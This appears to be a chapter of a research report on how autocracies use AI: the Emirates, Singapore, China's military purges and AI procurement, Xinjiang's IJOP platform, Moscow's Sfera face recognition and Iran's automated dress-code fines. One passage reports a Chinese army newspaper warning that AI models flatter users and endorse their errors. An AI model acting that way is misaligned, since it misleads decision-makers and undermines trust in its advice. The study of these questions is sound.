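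Purchases may also outlast the fear that prompted them. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* warns that high replacement costs can lock buyers in. A ruler who bought cameras because he felt threatened may still have them ten years later, when he feels safe. A researcher working from a list of countries that own them would then count him as a secure adopter.

Some governments seem to worry about who controls their systems, and they respond by spreading the risk. Feldstein finds that most governments avoid relying on a single country or supplier. Saudi Arabia hired Huawei for safe cities, the British firm BAE for mass surveillance and Japan's NEC for facial-recognition cameras. Thai officials described using several suppliers as ordinary diplomatic balancing, so the practice doesn't prove that rulers fear sabotage. But it does limit the damage that one supplier could do. Because it also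 means more purchases, counting them would overstate how eager a cautious government is to adopt AI.

Other rulers accept much closer dependence on foreign suppliers. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Feldstein cites, Huawei technicians in Uganda and Zambia helped officials spy on political opponents, including by intercepting encrypted messages. Uganda then agreed to buy a facial-recognition system from Huawei for $126 million. The technicians learned whom the governments were watching but had no power to order arrests.

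### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is an oil-rich federation of seven monarchies with little visible unrest. Ruling families, not a party, settle the succession, and citizens are a small minority of the population. Frantz and colleagues count it as a single regime that has lasted since 1971, and rank it slightly above China for average digital repression between 2000 and 2017. Its government has since promised to hand half of federal operations to AI agents, which suggests that a ruler need not be in obvious danger to adopt AI.

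The eagerness of the Emirates is evidence about tools with little authority, as the survival calculation from the section on formal models shows. Suppose the ruler already has a 98 per cent chance of keeping power over some period, and a working surveillance system would raise it to 98.5 per cent. The money hardly matters to him, so he should buy the system as long as the risk that it brings him down is below about 0.5 per cent. A camera network that only sends alerts can meet that strict limit. An armed system that acts alone would have to meet the same limit, and he has no pressing need to take the chance.

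The Emirates' heavy use of AI is also consistent with the trade study. The study's fixed-effects design relies on countries whose unrest rises and falls, so a country that is calm every year adds almost nothing to the estimate. Unrest may affect when unstable governments buy AI, while wealth and ambition lead calm ones to buy it anyway.

It is less certain that the rulers feel safe. Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid for his foreign battalion in 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world. Such precautions may partly explain the calm, in which case low unrest is poor evidence that rulers have little fear of revolt. Contract dates would help test this too. Fear of revolt would be the better explanation if purchases jumped after the 2011 uprisings, and money would be the better one if purchases followed oil revenue.

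Singapore, like the Emirates, is rich and stable, but it has a ruling party. In 2018 it announced a trial meant to lead to facial recognition on every public lamppost, officially for crowd analysis and counter-terrorism (Feldstein, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*). Yet Frantz and colleagues, whose figures end just before that announcement, rank Singapore near the bottom among dictatorships for digital repression. Money and security can explain why both governments could experiment with surveillance AI, but not why the Emirates repressed so much more with digital tools.

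## The Chinese army between purges and AI

Nobody has yet tested across countries whether autocrats buy more AI after purging their officers, so this section uses China as a test case. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Communist Party rather than the state. Since 2023, Xi Jinping has removed most of its highest commanders, while the army has experimented with AI in almost every part of its work. If fear of insiders makes a party-based regime more or less willing to use AI, there should be some sign of it in China.

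### The purges

The removals began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, according to the journal China Leadership Monitor. Several dozen generals and admirals then lost their posts. In October 2025 the party dismissed nine officers together. They included Miao Hua, the army's political chief, and He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior officer, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

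In *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, the China scholar Fravel estimates that the army's leadership has roughly 176 posts and cites a database of 101 senior officers who held such posts and have since lost them or disappeared from view. Some posts have lost more than one holder, so fewer than 101 of the 176 posts are affected.

The commission normally has seven members, but only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remain. Zhang made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, the political scientist Lim (2026) wrote in August that the party's Central Committee could refill the commission in a single meeting. Lim concluded that Xi either accepts the damage to secure loyalty or no longer needs the commission, because authority now runs through him and his personal staff.

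The Central Committee met in October without filling the commission's empty seats. It promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top governing body, but he is still the commission's only member besides Xi, ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports. Xi has rebuilt the level below more quickly. By August, newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, though acting officers seemed to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). In November, observers used the insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing to identify new heads of the theatre commands, the regional headquarters that would run a war (The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026)).

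The official accusations suggest that Xi saw a threat from insiders. When the party expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in September, it accused them of forming cliques, being disloyal to the party and taking huge bribes (Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026)). The Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* notes that official statements also accused them of challenging Xi's authority. After the October meeting, a discipline official said "serious hidden dangers" had been removed from the party, state and military (Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026)).

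But a regime that removes a general will call him disloyal whatever the reason. Lim considers the real cause uncertain and mentions analysts who think the two men disagreed with Xi about how fast the army could modernize. A leader who can arrest his top general without visible resistance may also have little to fear from the rest, at least for a while. So a purge, like a failed coup, can suggest that a leader is either more or less insecure.

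The expulsions confirmed at the October meeting do point to distrust beyond the two generals. Sixteen of the 33 people expelled came from the military. The list in 蕃新聞's *33人遭開除黨籍軍方占16人 解放軍報喊從嚴治黨* (2026), on a Taiwanese news site, includes at least four political commissars, the officers through whom the party watches other officers, and a former deputy head of the commission's science and technology body. Xi has therefore lost some of the people who would check his commanders' loyalty and at least one who might have helped him judge new technology.

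### Human command in the army's newspaper

The Chinese army's settled position, at least on paper, is that humans make the final command decisions when AI is used. Lim traced this position through more than 145,000 articles that the *People's Liberation Army Daily* published between January 2018 and June 2026. About 57,000 dealt with AI, command or party control. Articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, articles that mentioned AI, "intelligentization" (the army's word for bringing AI into its operations) or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513.

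Lim reads this as a promise that the newspaper repeats more often as its enthusiasm for AI grows. The figures support a slightly weaker claim, because assertions of human authority rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent of all AI articles. Articles that link AI to command roughly tripled meanwhile, so within that narrower group the share rose by little more than a tenth. The assertions have kept pace with coverage of AI in command, but the counts don't show that the army has become much more anxious about the subject.

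Lim's counts come from searching the full text of every article for Chinese terms about AI, command and party control, then using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to identify themes. An article counted as affirming human authority if it used language such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop" to place the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a person. Because nobody read and classified each article by hand, the counts are a better guide to how often phrases appear than to what writers meant by them. For example, an article might count as affirming human authority even if it describes human control as an early stage that better machines will make unnecessary.

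The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, and nothing appears in it without approval. Its articles show which position the army has been willing to print for more than eight years, a period in which the commission lost most of its members. As Lim acknowledges, they can't show what officers believe in private. An article from 2018 already called the human being the "leading factor" in war, so the purges can't be the reason the army adopted this view.

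The position also leaves more room for machines than it first appears to. Writers in the newspaper use a common military scale on which a human is in the loop, on the loop or out of it. A human in the loop has to approve each action, so the machine only informs or recommends. With a human on the loop, which is the third level of delegation, the machine goes ahead unless the human stops it. According to Lim, the writers accept that commanders may delegate "bounded autonomy" as long as they keep the authority to intervene. A drone that attacks unless its operator objects could satisfy that rule. The rule excludes a system that nobody can stop, or for which no officer answers.

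The articles' stated reason is that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Arguments about the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber arguments about party control by well over 20 to one, which is a little surprising in a newspaper whose editorials constantly demand obedience to the party. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, because an argument in professional language can still serve a political purpose.

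### What the army tries to buy

Procurement records give a different view, because they show what the army wants to buy rather than what it wants others to think it believes. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the requests, then checked a large subset by hand against the Chinese originals. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analyses the requests that concern command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

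The army asked for tools to predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. It also asked for planning aids for commanders and for software that combines satellite, radar and video data to find ships and vehicles. Many requests concerned submarines, where the United States has an advantage. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often three to six months away, which suggests that the projects were experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems.

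The requests don't use the report's four levels of delegation, but their descriptions indicate roughly where the products would fall.

| What the army asked for | What it would do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Event forecasting | Predicts where unrest or political tension will develop | Informs |
| Target recognition | Finds, identifies and tracks ships, vehicles and satellites | Informs |
| Command planning aid | Helps a commander plan a response to major events | Recommends |
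| Personnel screening | Scores phone users by the risky websites they register on and issues warnings | Informs |
| Network defence | Acts against a weakness it has discovered in a computer network | Decides or acts alone |
| Missile and torpedo guidance | Tells the target from its surroundings | Acts alone after launch |

Most of the purchases therefore stay at the two lower levels. American doctrine divides targeting into finding, fixing, tracking, choosing a weapon, attacking and assessing the damage. Most of the Chinese targeting requests concern the first three steps, and a few the last. The exceptions in the table are narrow jobs that armed forces have long given to machines because no human can react quickly enough or follow a torpedo to its target.

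One request that could matter more sought a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances above 200 miles. A few operators would struggle to steer that many aircraft by hand, so the aircraft would presumably need considerable autonomy. This resembles Horowitz's idea of a small group of loyalists running a large force. The published description doesn't specify who would approve an attack or whether the aircraft would be armed.

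The study probably understates how much autonomy the army sought, because Probasco and colleagues largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for later work and their data exclude classified documents. Because the study covers requests, it also can't show whether any of these products worked or whether units adopted them. An earlier CSET study found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years, so the army did sign many contracts, though contracting for a prototype falls well short of handing decisions to AI.

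### Distrust of skill and distrust of loyalty

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul go further in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), writing that China's leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. The army might therefore be tempted to use decision aids as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". It last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and the American think tank FPRI (2025) describes AI war games and predictive models as China's substitute for combat experience.

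This is distrust of the officers' skill. A leader can think his generals are incompetent without expecting them to overthrow him, and the two problems need different remedies. Software that suggests better plans helps an inexperienced commander who wants to obey, but it does nothing to stop an experienced one who wants to march on the capital, and may even help him. The procurement study also describes the problem as a lack of trust in officers' decision-making skills, so it is evidence about military weakness more than about elite threat.

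Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, comes closer to the loyalty argument. She suggests that if corruption continues at the top of the army, its leaders could seek AI command systems "to overcome potential disloyalty", though she considers such systems a distant prospect. PLA researchers worry about political risk, bias, unreliable machines and a shortage of good data and talent.

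The requests most relevant to loyalty are for tools to watch people. The army wanted to screen the online activity of thousands of people, detect gambling from their payment records, recover data from deleted apps and spot attempts to get around internet censorship. Probasco and colleagues think the targets may include the army's own personnel but can't be sure. If they do, the army is choosing the easier response to distrust, which is to keep its officers and use machines to monitor them. After the January investigations, the Jamestown Foundation also expected Xi to tighten monitoring, even where he chose commanders for their expertise.

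The timing of the requests is also a problem. They date from 2023 and 2024, and the earliest came before the first removals in the Rocket Force. All of them came before the investigation of Zhang Youxia, so they can't show how Xi responded to his break with his top general. The army's interest in AI is also older than the purges. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, whose authors already saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States militarily but worried about the obstacles.

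Foreign threats alone could explain most of the buying. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) argues that the army concentrates on war and leaves internal control largely to others, with exceptions such as the Hong Kong garrison and the military districts in Tibet and Xinjiang. The heavy demand for tools to find American submarines fits that view. So does a newspaper commentary published after the war on Iran, which called the campaign a turning point and urged the army to integrate AI faster (Liu Zhen, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*).

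### Autonomy and absolute control

The party wants the speed of autonomous weapons and absolute control over everyone who uses force in its name. These aims conflict most when communications fail. If an enemy jams the link to headquarters, a drone that needs permission to act is useless, while one that can act without permission is an armed unit outside the party's command until the link is restored.

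Xi's own reforms sharpen this conflict. Under the Chairman Responsibility System, all major military decisions go to him. Small Wars Journal describes the result as a rigid hierarchy at odds with the decentralized way modern forces fight, since even tactical authority can end up with one person. Larry Wortzel, a former American military attaché in Beijing, argues that the army lacks an effective command structure because commissars share power equally with operational commanders, and that AI weapons will make this worse (Washington Times, 2025). Requiring two officers to agree before a unit acts is a sensible precaution against mutiny, but it would cancel much of the time that a faster machine saves.

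AI might also ease the conflict. If Xi could write the rules for a swarm of drones in advance, he would depend less on the judgement of a distant colonel. That might appeal to a party that has spent decades trying to make officers carry out its instructions exactly. But rules written in Beijing would have to cover situations nobody there foresaw, and a few programmers would turn the party's wishes into software. The party would have to supervise those programmers as closely as it now supervises generals, probably with commissars who understand less of the work.

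In 2026 the army's newspaper warned that AI models tend to give users the answers they want, and even to endorse obvious errors. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, by the journalist Liu Zhen, reports that the newspaper called this a "severe threat" to an army that increasingly relies on automated systems. Training methods that reward answers people like can produce this tendency. The danger arises even when the machine has no power to act. A commander who has already chosen a plan may receive an assessment that supports it and omits the alternatives, and mistake this for independent advice.

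Such a warning gives the party a reason to keep a human in charge, but a general who prefers agreeable answers can still be misled by a machine that supplies them, even if he has the final say. A leader surrounded by frightened subordinates is even more exposed, because he may have turned to AI to get advice free of flattery.

### False reports

Even an adviser that didn't flatter would need honest information, and Lim argues that the purges make that harder to get. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report that their units are ready for war, whether or not they are. A decision aid that relies on those reports repeats their errors in a form that looks objective. The censorship AI that Yang tested had a similar weakness, because people under repression hid what they thought.

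Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 of an army's 100 battalions are ready to fight. With fairly honest reporting, one in ten of the 40 unready battalions claims to be ready. Headquarters then sees 64 ready battalions, and 94 per cent of them really are. If fear leads eight in ten of the unready battalions to lie, headquarters sees 92, and only 65 per cent of them are ready. If a planning program relied on those reports, about one in three of the battalions it sent into battle would be unfit.

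Testing might not reveal the fault. If officers have also fabricated the exercise results, the program's predictions will match the records because both reflect the same lies. An experienced staff officer might notice that a battalion with no spare parts can't be as good as it claims, but the purges have removed many people with such experience.

Systems that work from sensors are affected much less. Sonar recordings of submarines and satellite images of ships don't depend on whether a colonel fears for his career. Lim therefore limits the argument to tools that use readiness assessments, logistics data, personnel records and other information the bureaucracy produces. A leader who had lost faith in his commanders would want these tools most. The purges may thus leave Xi with AI that is better at targeting than at strategic advice, although sensor-based systems still need realistic combat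 data, which the PLA also lacks.

Chinese military writers discuss parts of this problem openly. Lim found about 340 articles on AI and data quality, rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. Some writers warn that skewed training data could make a model waste fire on secondary targets. The term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the following six months. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". But Lim tried several combinations of search terms and found no article that connects officers' fear of the purges with the data that military AI would use.

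The obvious explanation for that silence, which Lim accepts as possible, is that no editor could publish the claim that the chairman's campaign teaches officers to lie. Military professionals may understand the problem well. But an army that can't discuss a problem in its own press will find it harder to correct, though staff could still deal with it in classified papers.

Lim's argument is weaker where it assumes that the purges have made reporting worse. The evidence is a plausible incentive and a set of rules against faking, which show that faking happens but not that it has increased. The rise from six mentions to 24 could reflect a campaign to expose fabrication. Some of the purged officers may have bought promotions and invented results, so removing them could make reports more honest. Xinhua says that the anti-corruption campaign has improved the army's combat effectiveness, but it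 would say so whether reporting had improved or worsened. Nobody outside the army has compared its readiness reports before and after the purges with what its units could do.

If false reporting is as serious as Lim suspects, a leader could also collect less information from officers and more from machines, such as tanks that record their own mileage and faults. That would improve the data but also take away a commander's control over how Beijing sees his unit. Distrust could then speed up the automation of reporting long before it affects the decision to fire weapons.

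### Caution, self-protection or substitution

The army's insistence on human command might reflect the party's caution. The newspaper belongs to a commission that Xi chairs, so the position could hardly have lasted since 2018 against his wishes. Weapons that act without orders are an obvious problem for a party that demands absolute control, and the article on flattering AI shows that official writers can point out a weakness in the technology. But if the party were mainly worried about losing control, the articles might include more about party authority. They are mostly about responsibility on the battlefield. Meanwhile, the army is ordering prototypes on very short deadlines.

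Officers may also be protecting themselves, since a rule that only a commander can bear responsibility for war keeps commanders necessary. Lim points out that defending commanders' authority also defends the professional officer corps against political interference. This fits the expectation that people inside a party regime will resist machines that replace them. But officers could promote this view in print only because the leadership approved of it, or at least did not object. Chinese officers may also say that commanders must decide simply because most professional soldiers think so. *China's AI Arsenal* notes that the American military requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its AI systems, even though American generals don't fear a party purge.

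Lim favours a third explanation, in which Xi is gradually replacing people he doesn't trust with machines, despite what the army publishes. In this account, Xi purges commanders he distrusts and turns to AI in the hope that machines will serve him better, and the long vacancies at the top suggest that he can manage without a full commission. This explains why a leader would weaken his high command while preparing it for a possible war. But the explanation has the least direct support, since no document in these studies links a removed general to a system that took over his work.

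The way Xi has handled vacant posts so far is evidence against the idea that AI is replacing purged officers. He has promoted new generals to the theatre commands instead of leaving their work to machines, and there is no public sign that programs once used for recommendations are now used to make decisions. He has left seats on the commission empty, but their power seems to have gone to him and his staff. The clearest case of replacement in the procurement records involves the people who check on soldiers for the party, because screening tools could take over part of their work. But these records show only what the army asked for, and the tools may not be aimed at soldiers.

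The purges have left fewer people who could resist if Xi reversed the rule on human command. In a working party committee, senior generals could object to a system that made them unnecessary or that only the leader's office controlled. A commission made up of Xi and a discipline inspector offers little such resistance. Other parts of the party may still slow him down, and he has his own reasons to be careful, but the army's restraint now depends more on his judgement than it did when its newspaper first promised that commanders would decide.

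## Police and protest control in China, Russia and Iran

Police forces already use software to pick people out and detain them, whereas army requests for prototypes show only what an army would like to have. Some of the people detained have described what happened. China, Russia and Iran allow a rough comparison between types of autocracy. China is a party-based regime, though a heavily personalized one, and Russia under Putin is much closer to one-man rule. Iran is a clerical regime, in which a senior cleric ranks above the elected president and strong security bodies such as the Revolutionary Guards protect the system.

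This section covers what the software decided in each country, who acted on those decisions, and whether the software gained authority when the regime came under pressure. Buying more cameras after a crisis expands surveillance but does not necessarily transfer any decisions from officers to software.

### How the Xinjiang platform flags people

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The government's "Strike Hard" campaign there followed violent incidents such as the bombing of a market in 2014, and from late 2016 officials detained Muslims on a huge scale. The officials were guided by the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that collects data about residents and flags some of them for investigation. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers obtained a copy of the phone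 app that connects officials to the platform, and a German security company reverse-engineered it. They could see what the app told officials to do, but without a password they could learn little about how the central system worked.

The platform collects data from street cameras, checkpoints, the gates of housing estates and devices that detect nearby phones. Officials add details during home visits, including a person's height and the colour of their car. The platform checks this data against rules about normal behaviour. The app prompts an official to investigate if, for example, someone drives a car registered to another person, uses an unusual amount of electricity or leaves their registered area without permission. The official visits the person, asks questions and enters the answers in the app.

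Human Rights Watch couldn't tell how far the central system goes beyond such if-then rules. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems in six countries, also reports that the cameras in Xinjiang use advanced image recognition but that simple rules determine the detentions. The best-known case of AI policing may therefore rely more on merged databases than on machine prediction.

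Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet listing more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom officials sent to "political education" camps after the platform had apparently flagged them. One woman's entry records four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang it, and her sister answered. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detention in about a tenth of the entries, but alleged no act of violence in any of these. Police and other officials made the decisions, apparently without prosecutors or courts.

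Another leaked document, ICIJ's *“Integrated Joint Operation Platform” Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2019), gives figures for four prefectures in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published it. The platform flagged 24,412 people that week, about 3,500 a day, and officials reported these outcomes after checking them:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
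|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The officials therefore detained two-thirds of the people flagged, or 87 per cent excluding those they could not yet detain. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that the officials thought almost everyone the algorithms picked out deserved detention. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", ICIJ reports. But OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office, says the documents appear to be official and describes the same pattern of automatic flags followed by police checks.

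Of the four levels of delegation, the platform operated at the level of recommending. Under the bulletin, officials were to choose between criminal detention, education and training, interrogation and surveillance according to the tags on each person's record. Many flags led to detention, but the rate varied widely between prefectures. Officials detained 92 per cent of the people flagged in Hotan and 32 per cent in Kizilsu. Some of that gap may reflect people they could not find, and the local figures in the English translation don't quite add up, but a difference this large suggests that local officials still influenced who was detained.

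One official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that the checks had become less strict. At first, police took away anyone officials marked as suspicious, and each place had an arrest quota. Later, officials rarely marked anyone. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had just been working in his fields and, once he said yes, record that all was well. They had too many cases to check properly, and everyone wanted to leave. If this account is typical, the same kind of flag could put a person in a camp one year and lead only to a few leading questions the next.

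In Xinjiang, automation created a great deal of work for people. The region's leaders responded to weak checks by demanding better ones. The bulletin describes mediocre work and a fearful mood, and in a handwritten note the security official Zhu Hailun orders more intensive examinations. The app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, so superiors could use it to watch their own staff as well as residents. The government also sent more people. OHCHR reports that, by the government's own count, about 1.1 million officials have "paired up" with 1.6 million local people since 2016 for regular visits.

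Officials later used the platform's data for other purposes, such as vetting applicants for police jobs and welfare. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that the platform's manufacturer built a similar system in Yinchuan, far outside Xinjiang. These changes expanded surveillance, but neither the app nor the leaked files show the platform detaining anyone without an official's decision. However, the version of the app that Human Rights Watch examined dates from November 2017, and secrecy makes it impossible to say how much authority the central system has today.

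### The calibration dilemma

Any system that searches a whole population for a rare kind of person will raise mostly false alarms. Somebody has to set the threshold at which a person counts as risky. Lowering it reduces missed threats but increases the false alarms that anger harmless people, and raising it does the opposite. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

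In one of their examples, a system is 99 per cent accurate and one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat. The first row of the table applies these figures to a population of ten million adults, 1,000 of whom are threats. The other rows use invented figures for stricter thresholds.

| Threshold | Threats flagged | Threats missed | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
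| Low: catches 99% of threats, wrongly flags 1% of others | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Higher: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 700 | 300 | 9,999 | 7% |
| Highest: catches 30%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 23% |

If the police can check 2,000 people a day, they need about 50 days to check everyone flagged at the low threshold, and 99 of every 100 of those people are harmless. At the highest threshold, they finish in less than a day but miss most of the threats.

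Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that delegation makes the choice harder, because a system that acts alone is fast, but even a small error rate leads to thousands of wrongful punishments. Human checks prevent some of these but create a backlog, which removes much of the speed that made AI attractive.

If one adult in 100 became an active opponent during an uprising, the low threshold would flag 99,000 opponents and 99,000 harmless people, so half of the flags would be right. But the police would need 99 days to check everyone flagged, and the opponents would already be in the streets.

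Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't remove the dilemma, but it could greatly reduce it. If a system still caught 99 per cent of threats and wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100,000, about 91 per cent of its flags would be right. Better engineering is less able to address their other arguments, which are that people change their behaviour once they know what triggers a flag and that officials distort the data to please their superiors.

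Another objection is that the dilemma assumes false alarms harm the regime, which may not be true in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch concluded from the Aksu list that the vast majority of the people flagged had done nothing unlawful or violent, and officials detained them anyway. A regime that doesn't fear the anger of a heavily policed minority can set a very low threshold for flagging people and not worry about which detainees are dangerous.

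False alarms do more damage when they affect the majority, as China's health code did during the COVID-19 pandemic. The code gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home. Some people went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Demonstrations against the pandemic rules broke out in many cities that November, and on 7 December the government abruptly relaxed the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

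The health code is an imperfect example because it was designed to estimate the risk of infection, and the government also had economic reasons to drop its pandemic rules. The authorities detained or pressured some protesters even as they relaxed those rules, and there is no sign that they became more tolerant of dissent.

The Henan episode shows more about control, because the system obeyed local officials who were using it for their own purposes. A ruler could tolerate that when the victims were bank depositors, but would be alarmed if they were members of his own government.

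Chinese police still describe AI as an aid. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, quotes their maxim, "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and reports that police robots may identify suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone. City management may be handing decisions to AI faster. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a system, first in Yichang and Wuyishan, that according to Weber can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, while humans set its goals and approve crucial steps. Weber also describes a hypothetical case in which such a system punishes protesters by itself, by blocking their use of public transport and restricting their cars.

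Weber sees a dilemma for the Chinese Communist Party, because an AI system that nobody fully understands could go wrong, and so could human judgement. In 2024 officials in Henan spent weeks monitoring a student craze for night-time cycling, then hurriedly banned it when tens of thousands of riders clogged a highway.

### Moscow's metro before and after the invasion

Sfera ("Sphere"), the face-recognition system in the Moscow metro, has a narrower task than the Xinjiang platform. It compares passengers' faces with a watch list and alerts the police, who stop anyone it matches. Finding a known face is much easier than finding an unknown threat among millions of people. Sania and colleagues describe Sfera as a payment system that the authorities turned against dissenters, but most accounts treat it as a surveillance system.

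In the case of the activist Nikolai Glukhin, police chose the target and made the arrest, and software helped them find him. *The stalker state* (2023), by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, explains that he travelled on the metro in 2019 with a life-size cut-out of a political prisoner. Officers from the police's anti-extremism centre found a video of this on the messaging app Telegram, identified him, and followed his movements on camera footage. Police then detained him in a metro carriage.

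In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. The case file didn't explicitly mention face recognition, so the judges inferred its use from Glukhin's account and the official description of the search. Since the Russian police can evidently use the technology without recording it in their files, OVD-Info's count of 595 uses against dissenters by August 2023 is a minimum.

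Russian police changed tactics in 2021. According to OVD-Info's *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters*, officers largely left a Moscow rally alone that April, then began to visit and detain participants a few days later. OVD-Info had counted 219 such delayed detentions across Russia in 2018, but most were isolated cases. Amnesty International warned in *Russia* (2021) that protesters who avoided arrest at a rally were no longer safe afterwards.

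Delayed arrests are also easier for police to accept. An officer who might refuse to beat a crowd will probably still detain one passenger whose name is on a list. Face recognition could therefore reduce a ruler's worry about disobedience even if humans still make every arrest. It's unclear whether Russian leaders chose delayed arrests for this reason.

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian police began to detain people who might protest in the future. Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* reports that an OVD-Info lawyer called the practice new. OVD-Info counted at least 141 such detentions in 2022, on public holidays and at tense moments such as the announcement of a military draft in September. On the Russia Day holiday that June, face recognition helped police detain 43 people in the Moscow metro,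 according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022). Officers told some of them they were on a "Russia Day bulletin". Several were later released without legal consequences.

Other evidence supports these accounts. For *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations. All but one understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 said officials had referred to Sfera. According to an extract published by beSpacific under the same title, Reuters also reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters.

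The invasion therefore changed whom the police looked for and how early they acted. These accounts don't show any change in what the software was used to determine, which was still whether a face matched one on the list. But some discretion did move from officers to officials at the centre, so face recognition can give those officials more power even when the software's role stays the same. An officer who stops a passenger named in a holiday bulletin doesn't need to ask what the passenger has done, because whoever compiled the bulletin has already decided.

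Almost anyone could end up on the list. In some cases, police admitted listing people because they had been prosecuted for protesting or for "discrediting" the army. The International Press Institute's *Russia* describes an activist whom Sfera matched in 2021 with a photo from a 2012 article about an assault on him. By the end of 2022, OVD-Info had helped detainees file 18 lawsuits over preventive detentions. In every case it knew of, the lower courts refused to find the detention unlawful.

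Still, political policing may have been a small part of how Moscow used Sfera. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* reports that, according to Moscow officials, the system detected 221 wanted criminal suspects in one month. By comparison, there were 141 known preventive detentions in all of 2022. A government may buy such a system mainly to catch criminals and later use it against opponents by adding their names to its watchlist.

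Surveillance in Russia continued to grow after the Wagner mutiny of June 2023, but the reports cited here don't show whether the mutiny made Putin give software more authority or less. It should be more revealing than any protest, because the threat came from armed insiders, yet these reports all concern the public. OVD-Info's account, published less than six weeks after the mutiny, covers protesters, people avoiding the draft, and plans for cameras at the border. Carlson, Laine and colleagues (2024) used leaked Kremlin documents to show that the state was funding face recognition to look for "disloyal and destructive" people, and they report that police used it to arrest people who attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, cites reports from 2025 about cameras in St Petersburg that supposedly recognize ethnicity.

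Russia's technology has also fallen short of its ambitions. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that as of May 2026 only about 7 per cent of the country's 15 million cameras, or roughly one million, were connected to AI. The domestic security service, the FSB, had ordered a system called Spider to pick out opposition figures from media coverage and forecast protests. Spider would only have given duty officers information, but the contractor couldn't make it work, so they continued to prepare the daily summaries with their existing tools.

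### Fines and gunfire in Iran

Protests swept Iran in 2022 after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, who had detained her over her headscarf. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the government responded by installing AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. The Insider describes much more extensive automation. In its account, algorithms identify women with uncovered hair in cars, shopping centres and streets using the national biometric passport database. The system then fines them, blocks their bank accounts and sends them court summonses, all without direct police involvement.

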